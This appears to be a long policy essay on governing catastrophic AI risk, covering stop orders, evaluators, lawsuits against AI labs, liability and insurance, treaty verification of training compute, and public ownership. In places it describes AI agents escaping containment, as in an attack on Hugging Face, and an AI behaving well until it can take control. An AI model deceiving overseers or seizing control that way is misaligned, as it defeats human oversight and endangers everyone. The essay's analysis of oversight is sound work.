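The result under the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft depends on the word "imminent". Both texts define an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", and Wiblin thinks it unclear whether a 10% chance of extinction over the next year would qualify. On a literal reading, that risk would be present as soon as the run began, even if the deaths were not about to happen, so the Secretary would have a good argument that it was imminent. But a judge might take "imminent" in its everyday sense and want evidence that disaster was days or weeks away.

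That reading would suit a gas leak better than it suits this run. If the danger were spread evenly over the year, the chance of extinction during a 45-day order would be about 1.3%. A judge might well find extinction too unlikely to count as imminent, although a 1.3% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 100 million expected deaths.

The government would also find it harder to supply the evidence under the AEGIS draft. The staff's 10% estimate is a judgement about a system that nobody fully understands, and it doesn't include a date or a detailed account of how people would die. If the company offered extra monitoring, the government would have to prove that this was not enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the run first and collect better evidence over the next 45 days.

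Keeping the run stopped for a year would take nine successful court cases under the AEGIS draft. The FRONTIER Act would require a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with a written finding for the final order and for each renewal. Renewal makes sense if the danger may pass, as with a security flaw the company can repair, but it makes less sense if the company lacks a method for controlling the system, because the government would have to keep proving that nobody had found one.

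Amodei's outline fits this case best, because it doesn't require the danger to be imminent and weak safeguards alone would be enough to block a model. But it is only an outline, and much would depend on the thresholds a statute set. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, had the opposite worry. He objected that Amodei had written a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

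### What evaluators can find out

In the example somebody told the authorities, but normally the authorities would depend on evaluators, and there may not be enough good ones. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would require a federal centre to evaluate every frontier model before release, but the centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that such a rule would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up. Khan also notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the dangers in the example. Since there are only about five frontier developers, Khan suggests that government evaluators might be quicker and more independent than a private evaluation industry, which does not yet exist.

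Congress could make matters worse by overriding state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act would preempt them from the day it became law, but would give developers up to a year to publish the frameworks it requires. Delaying preemption would close that gap.

Private evaluators also have an incentive to please the companies that hire them. The AEGIS draft would require evaluators to register but not to hold a licence, and Bullock expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. Hot Air, a conservative site, complains that many people who could do this work have received money from Anthropic or have personal ties to it. The FRONTIER Act requires rules on conflicts of interest, which would help, but strict rules would shrink an already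 small pool of experts.

Even an independent evaluator relies largely on information that the company collects. The FAA had this problem with the 737 MAX. It had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing's employees, and Boeing staff misled the agency about the software that later contributed to the plane's two crashes. OpenAI's case was harder in one respect, because the company did not understand its own warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report within 72 hours has no effect until somebody recognises the danger, because the 72 hours begin only then.

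Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious objection to any system that lets a company proceed unless an evaluator finds a danger. It is weaker if the company must prove safety first, because a company that can't tell how dangerous its model will become would then have to wait. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei has suggested a similar checkpoint, where a model that reaches a certain level of ability cannot advance without evidence of specific safety properties.

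Nuclear regulation applies this before the dangerous stage. Traditionally, an American power company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so the regulator can refuse before there is any fuel in the core. A comparable AI law would require separate approvals before a large training run, before the company used the model for its own research, and before release. The company in the example would then have needed permission to begin, and its own staff's estimate would have been a good reason to refuse.

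## Enforcement by lawsuits, liability and insurance

Opponents of a dangerous project can ask a court to stop it under existing laws. Four American nonprofits did this on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI in a state court in San Francisco. The nonprofits want an immediate order forbidding each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it already has, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

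The suit comes close to asking a judge to enforce the principle. Much of its evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the plaintiffs cite Amodei's 25% estimate and Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Altman was probably joking, as another man who sued OpenAI has conceded.

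### What the nonprofits have to show

California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of its business code, forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Judges can use it against a practice that conflicts with a policy the state has adopted elsewhere, so the plaintiffs do not need a statute about superintelligence. They rely on state policies that promote the safe development of frontier AI, protect computers from break-ins and stop businesses from creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone has a right to, such as clean air or a safe road. The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own.

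Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under section 17200, California's unfair competition law, only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Fear of extinction doesn't meet that requirement. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice as such a loss, but not the cost of suing. Groups that campaign on AI safety may therefore be able to sue.

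The dispute must also be ripe, meaning it rests on facts rather than guesses about the future. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in help show that developers lose control of their models, but these incidents did limited damage. By contrast, when California counties won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, the paint was already in children's homes.

The companies will probably also argue that the question is political. California judges can refuse to apply the unfair competition law when it would require them to set complex economic policy, and deciding how capable AI may become looks very much like setting such policy. The state legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, and it chose disclosure over a ban. The plaintiffs could reasonably answer that a duty to disclose a danger is not permission to create it. A judge who accepted that answer would still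 need a way to measure whether a new model was "more capable", and might prefer a narrower order about how companies contain their tests.

The suit was still pending when Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

### Why the Hawaii case failed

The nonprofits had good reason to choose a state court, because a federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii in May 2025 to keep its products out of the state until it adopted safety measures. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that these included keeping its abandoned promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety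 research.

The judge dismissed the case that September. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that a threatened injury has to be "certainly impending", and that Hunt had described only what AI could do to Hawaii's jobs, tourism and culture. He had not shown that any of this would affect him differently from other residents. An order against OpenAI would also have achieved little, because other companies could have kept offering similar products. The judge did not need to decide whether AI regulation was a political question for Congress and the president, as OpenAI had argued. She let Hunt revise most of his claims, and in October she ordered OpenAI to respond to his new request for an injunction, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

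Other federal suits also failed. In June 2023 anonymous plaintiffs asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products, comparing AI to a plane that many experts think has at least a 10% chance of crashing, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They appear to have dropped the case later that year, judging by The Verge's *A lawsuit alleging privacy violations by OpenAI was dismissed*. In 2024 a California federal judge told people who had sued over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

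The "certainly impending" test ignores how large a harm would be, as does a narrow reading of "imminent" in the bills on stop orders. A certain loss of $100 would pass the test, but a 10% chance that everyone dies would not. Federal courts sometimes accept a "substantial risk" instead, and a plaintiff who relied on Hubinger's estimate would have a better chance under that test. The objection that a harm falls on everyone alike also seems weaker for extinction than for damage to tourism, since each person would lose their own life. Rival companies would still be a problem. The nonprofits reduced it by suing five developers at once, but an order in their favor would not bind Chinese companies.

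### The suits by states

State governments can sue more easily because they do not have to show that they lost money themselves. Most of them have sued over harm that has already happened.

| Who sued | When | Main harm alleged | Limit sought on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | May 2025 | Possible future harm to Hawaii | None of OpenAI's in Hawaii until it adopts safety measures |
| Florida | June 2026 | Shootings, suicides and addicted children | No new ones from OpenAI without outside oversight |
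| Eight states | October 2026 | Users coached to harm themselves or others | No self-improving ones from OpenAI unless aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | November 2026 | Catastrophic risk | None more capable than each company's current best |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe when they knew it was dangerous. It relies only on state law, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Uthmeier asked the court in September to limit new models, and his request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more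 safeguards, a commitment that a court order would make legally binding.

The harms in these suits do not closely match the limits. A judge who finds that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager's suicide has good grounds to order changes to ChatGPT, but much weaker grounds to restrict AI that does AI research. California's own suit may fit better. On November 16 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state proves this, an order about how OpenAI contains its agents would be a natural remedy, and it would cover training and testing as well as products on sale.

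### Why damages deter ordinary harms but not this one

Courts more often make companies pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying can also prevent harm. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and that courts value each life at $10 million. The owner can expect to pay 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so it will buy any safety valve that removes the risk for less than that, even if no regulator knows the valve exists.

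Liability deters owners only if they can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful and too much reason to take up risky activities. Causing harm worth ten times their wealth would cost them no more than causing harm equal to their wealth.

Suppose a company runs a 1% risk of killing eight billion people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is 0.01 × 8 billion × $10 million, or $800 trillion. Suppose also that the company is worth $1.4 trillion, which was about Anthropic's value at the top of its first price range, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. The company can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most 0.01 × $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion.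 If a year's delay would remove the risk but cost the company $50 billion in profits, the fear of damages would not give it enough reason to wait, even though the delay would prevent expected harm worth 16,000 times the lost profits.

Even a disaster far smaller than extinction could exceed what the company can pay. Damages for 140,000 deaths would use up its entire $1.4 trillion value, and any further deaths would cost it nothing. In practice the money would run out much sooner, because most of that value depends on future sales that a disaster would destroy. The roughly $130 billion that Anthropic had on hand before its share sale would cover damages for about 13,000 deaths.

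Even the $14 billion is too high for extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. The owners would die too, which should frighten them more than a lawsuit, but this gives them reason to consider the risk to their own lives, not to eight billion others.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has tried to reform liability law so that it deters catastrophe. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two faults in current law: victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

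To prove negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody knows what would make a frontier model safe. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. The law already treats some unusually dangerous activities this way, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability also gives a careful developer a reason to ask whether it should build the system at all, because it would have to pay for harm that occurs despite its precautions, which it would not under a negligence rule.

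The second part of the proposal deals with harms too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for these harms in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. When an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, the developer would also pay for the much worse harm it risked causing.

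Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so the expected harm from extinction is $80 billion. To make the developer bear that expected harm, a court would add $800 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. Before launch, the developer would face a 10% chance of paying that $800 billion, an expected payment of $80 billion.

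A company worth $1.4 trillion could just about pay that. But the 1% risk in the earlier illustration would require punitive damages of $8,000 trillion, so the company would be judgment-proof again. With a 10% chance of a smaller accident, it can pay the full damages only for extinction risks up to about one in 570,000. The proposal still helps above that level, because the most the company could expect to lose rises from $14 billion to $140 billion (10% of $1.4 trillion), which is enough to make the $50 billion delay worthwhile. Weil's remedy therefore cannot make a company bear the whole cost of a 1% risk, but it could change some important decisions.

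### The objections to Weil

This deterrent depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe. If the chance of one were 0.1% instead of 10%, the company's greatest expected loss from punitive damages would fall to $1.4 billion. With no chance of one, it would be zero. There have been warnings from present systems, such as OpenAI's agents. But the deterrent would be weakest in the case people fear most, because an AI that understood its situation might behave well until it could take control. The first serious accident would then be the catastrophe itself.

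Liability could also push companies to eliminate small accidents without doing much to prevent catastrophe, as Weil concedes in a reply to a reader. He would therefore tie punitive damages for a small accident to how much the precautions against it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better isolation of agents during tests might prevent both a break-in and an escape, so a break-in would bring high punitive damages. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice does little to prevent a takeover, so bad advice would bring no punitive damages. This limit is sensible, but a court would need to understand alignment rather well to apply it.

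Courts would also have to estimate the risk. In Weil's example, a jury that believed the chance of extinction was one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would award $8 trillion instead of $800 billion, and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, and Weil's $800 billion would be 8,000 times the compensation.

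Weil says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposal's political chances, but some people who take the risk seriously give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have proper powers. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. His argument is strong when companies can pay for the harm an accident causes. For extinction, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung seem to be right, since a regulator can refuse permission before anything goes wrong.

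### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with the required amount rising as their models gain dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If a company worth $1 trillion could cause $2 trillion in damage, it has no financial reason to worry about the second trillion. An insurer liable for that second trillion would charge a higher premium for a riskier system or refuse to cover it. The company would then pay for the risk before any accident, and could not go ahead if no insurer would cover it.

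Insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators to let them exclude it from their policies, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium, and AI systems change faster than the policies.

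Anthropic told investors much the same in the registration statement for its share sale, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company said that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to provide matching cover for a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. The nonprofits cite the November 10 version of the filing in their suit. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders, so the statement is only a weak admission. The arithmetic still supports it, because no industry could pay out $80,000 trillion.

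### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today the owner of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors share the rest, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

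Pooling gives the companies a reason to watch one another, because each pays for the others' accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up a body to inspect each other's plants. Among AI developers, pooling could partly offset the pressure of the race, because each company would have a reason to want its rivals to be careful and to report those that are not.

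The cap has the opposite effect, because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, nearly 12 times the American limit. Congress accepted the cap to help a new industry start, but frontier AI hardly needs help attracting investment. If five developers each pledged $100 billion, their pool could pay for 50,000 deaths, which would amply cover the accidents that most AI laws address. In a worse disaster, developers would be unable to pay all the damages (the judgment-proof problem), and a cap would also give them a legal right not to pay the excess.

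No insurance scheme, capped or uncapped, puts a price on extinction, because insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay and would never pay that one. A rational insurer might therefore offer cheap cover for a system that was very unlikely to cause small accidents but quite likely to kill everyone. The nuclear industry does not rely on insurance alone for safety, since its operators also need a licence.

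### Owners, directors and prosecutors

Limited liability makes the judgment-proof problem worse, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. An essay in Common Dreams argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that a firm's harms are insured, regulated or otherwise compensated, which does not hold for an existential harm. Ending the privilege would make more money available to victims of a disaster that killed 200,000 people. It would do little about extinction, since all the world's private wealth, roughly $500 trillion, is less than 1% of $80,000 trillion. The added liability would also fall on savers whose pension funds hold the shares but who have no say in how the company trains its models.

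The essay suggests making directors and managers personally liable if they certify a model as safe without due care or override safety findings, with no right to have the company or an insurer pay what they owe. This liability is better aimed because it falls on the people who make the decisions. A person who could lose a house and savings may be more cautious than a company that could lose a small part of its revenue, even if neither could pay for a catastrophe.

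Criminal law can go further by punishing people for creating a danger before anyone is hurt. Another Common Dreams essay compares AI executives who test models without proper safeguards to drunk drivers, whom courts can jail even if they get home safely. Many American states already have a crime of reckless endangerment, which typically means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk of death or serious injury to others. Prosecutors can charge it without waiting for a small accident to happen first, so it avoids the main weakness of Weil's proposal.

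Drunk driving is easier to prosecute than reckless AI development would be, because thousands of crashes have established how dangerous alcohol makes a driver and the law sets a limit that a breath test can measure. A prosecutor who charged an AI executive today would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, when experts disagree about whether it is 10% or close to zero. The best evidence would be the executive's own public estimates, so a prosecution would lead other executives to stop giving them. A legislature could avoid both problems by making specific acts criminal, such as starting a training run without a required test or hiding the test's results. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the executive broke the rule, whether or not the executive had publicly estimated the risk.

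## Enforcement across borders, and public ownership as an alternative

A national rule protects people only from companies inside the country. An American court could jail an executive in San Francisco for starting a forbidden training run, but not one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. A superintelligence that escaped control in Hangzhou would endanger Americans just as much as one that escaped in California.

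The time a country could gain by stopping alone depends on how far behind the others are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer might need a couple of years. Six months may be too low, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would slow down if those stopped improving. But even a year is short compared with the decades that Scher and his colleagues think a halt might have to last.

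### Whether states already have a duty to act

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They start from the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from other threats, including those from private companies. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, applies this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody has died. In a case that Torres Strait Islanders brought against Australia, it considered a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years ahead.

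The Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded in a 2017 opinion that a state can also be responsible for harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. By that reasoning, the United States owes a duty to people in other countries as well as to Americans.

Under the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues think the principle now extends to other dangers, so a government must not wait for proof that superintelligence would kill people. Even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for criticising the principle, accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

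This duty binds only states. Human-rights law places no direct obligations on OpenAI, and the UN's principles for businesses are voluntary. The legal status of precaution is also disputed. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had recognised it as a general rule of law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to use it to reverse the burden of proof. In the islanders' case, the committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

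Enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has ratified the covenant but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and China has never ratified it. A claim would have better prospects against Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the European Court of Human Rights could hear it. In 2024 that court ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, though the science of climate change is far more settled than that of AI risk. Even a successful claimant might not get a ban, because governments can choose how to meet the duty.

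Precaution may be more useful as a defence. If a country kept dangerous models off its market and another country complained under trade law, the first could rely on the views of respected scientists, even if they were in the minority. The World Trade Organization's judges accepted this in a case about asbestos.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Even if governments have a duty to act, they may be unable to tell whether other governments are cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

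Training can be easier to inspect than a germ laboratory because a frontier model needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose these steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistle-blowers, and track new ones from the factory.
2. **Register the data centres.** Within 120 days, owners move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a site that their government has declared to an international body. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments list the chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves them.
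3. **Inspect the sites.** Inspectors with continuing access confirm that the chips are there, and check whether they are training new models or only running existing ones.
4. **Report large runs.** Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer shows inspectors its code and data and estimates the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.

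The limits on cluster size and training compute reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size would need almost two years to reach 10^24.

The count would have to be very accurate, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world had chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1% of them, the equivalent of 160,000 H100s would go uncounted, 10,000 times as many as in the small cluster. If these worked together as efficiently as the chips in that cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in a week. The total is also growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

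Outsiders can already find large data centres. Miotti's essay in Persuasion describes how the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, or who is renting them from abroad.

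Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of visits to nuclear sites in its first few years. AI inspectors would need to see more than missile inspectors do, including code and training data, which are trade secrets and sometimes military secrets. The MIRI draft would forbid them from removing storage devices, but they could still remember a useful method.

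### What better methods do to the limit

The limit also becomes less protective as developers learn to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. To keep the same limit on ability, inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, lowering the threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

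Frontier models already need less computing than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, and many took considerably less. The FRONTIER Act, which starts at 10^26, would miss most of these models. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for treaties that rely on checking computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

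The MIRI limit of 10^24 operations is one hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it would still stop a training run close to 10^26. But if a dangerous model could be trained with 10^25 operations today, developers could train it within the limit in about two years. To keep up, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years, which is below the level at which the draft now requires any report.

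Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because researchers don't need a data centre until they test an idea at scale. A single invention can also use up years of safety margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

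The draft also assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If existing models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up work on its successors, so a treaty might need controls on running models from the start.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 against 137). A limit on loss would therefore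 have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz adds that loss depends on the text and on how a company splits it into pieces, so companies' figures are hard to compare.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, auditors inside the companies and a delay before companies use a new model to help build the next one. These measures track danger better than a count of computing operations does, but a foreign government can't observe any of them by satellite. A treaty therefore depends more on inspectors inside the other side's laboratories as computing matters less.

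### Two designs for a treaty

People have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft differs most from the plan in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which would concentrate the most dangerous research in one place, the Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC), instead of stopping it.

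| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and Wasil |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 operations, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine | Above 10^24 operations, except at MAGIC |
| Training that needs approval | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | A range below the ban, if the developer shows that its system is safe |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors and an international technical body | MAGIC, or a regulator it certifies |
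| Response to danger or violations | An order to pause a run; sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | A "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model, tested in regular drills |

A kill switch works well for an accident at a company whose government cooperates, but it does little if the government refuses to use it. For that case, the MIRI draft treaty provides for sanctions and disruption, which might work against a small country. Against China or the United States, disruption could mean sabotaging the data centres of a nuclear-armed state, with a risk of war. The treaty would therefore depend on both countries continuing to want it.

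The MIRI draft's voting rules also create a problem, because the United States and China could each veto major decisions. This makes sense for approving a training run, since either country could stop one it thought dangerous. But either could also block a lower limit. The head of the technical body could lower the limit for 30 days in an emergency, and for longer only if both countries agreed. As methods improved, a deadlock would leave in place a limit that allowed more dangerous models every year. It would work better to lower the limit automatically each year unless both countries voted to stop the reduction.

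*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better methods. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to the best hardware. This would require fewer inspectors, but only once someone had built reporting hardware that a government could not tamper with.

Miotti has since moved away from a central institution, and in September 2026 proposed a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and deter others from building it, without a global regulator. A coalition would be quicker to form, but its members would still need to know what the others were training.

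### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

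Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA).

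This is more cooperation than one would have expected from Trump's speech to the United Nations in September, and Scher and colleagues suggest starting with this kind of confidence-building. But neither government has publicly offered to limit training, register chips or admit inspectors. The promise about military decisions would not stop a company from training a superintelligence. The incident channel could help contain an accident if somebody recognises it in time, which OpenAI did not do before the attack on Hugging Face.

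The United States and China are competing over the chips that inspectors would need to count. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China catches up, Western governments will lose the control over supply that makes chips easy to track.

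### Taking the work out of private hands

If the objection is to private companies risking everyone's lives, governments could take over the work. A single government could nationalise its country's AI developers, or several could run a laboratory together. Nationalisation would be expensive in the United States, because the constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading.

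A change of owner does not by itself make a system safer. If the government buys a company and keeps the same staff, methods and timetable, the risk stays the same.

Public ownership could lower the risk indirectly by ending a race between companies. In the earlier example of two rivals, the risk was 20% when both skipped a long safety test and 10% when both ran it. A single owner of both would have no rival to beat and could run the test. But if only the United States nationalised its companies, the race with China would remain, and Bessent says that America "must stay ahead". A government that believes its security depends on winning may neglect safety as much as a company that wants profits.

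A single world laboratory would remove that rivalry too, and it would reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of five developers with independent errors, the chance that somebody wrongly takes an unsafe step would fall from 41% to 10%. This gain comes from stopping other developers, so it would be the same if governments gave the monopoly to a private company. It would be lost if the ban on other developers failed, which is why Miotti and Wasil combine MAGIC with a worldwide limit on computing.

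The three readings of the principle lead to different verdicts on these arrangements:

- Someone who thinks **nobody** may take the risk would reject a state laboratory as firmly as a private one. They could accept MAGIC while it only studied how to control AI, but not if its members later voted to gamble.
- Someone who wants **public permission** might accept nationalisation, because a public authority would be in charge. But the government would then be giving permission to itself, and it would also hold the concentrated power that critics of a veto fear.
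- Someone who wants **shared decisions** would reject nationalisation, because one country would still be deciding for the rest. They could accept a consortium if people everywhere had a real say. The MIRI draft's council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would not meet that test for people in Lagos or Jakarta.

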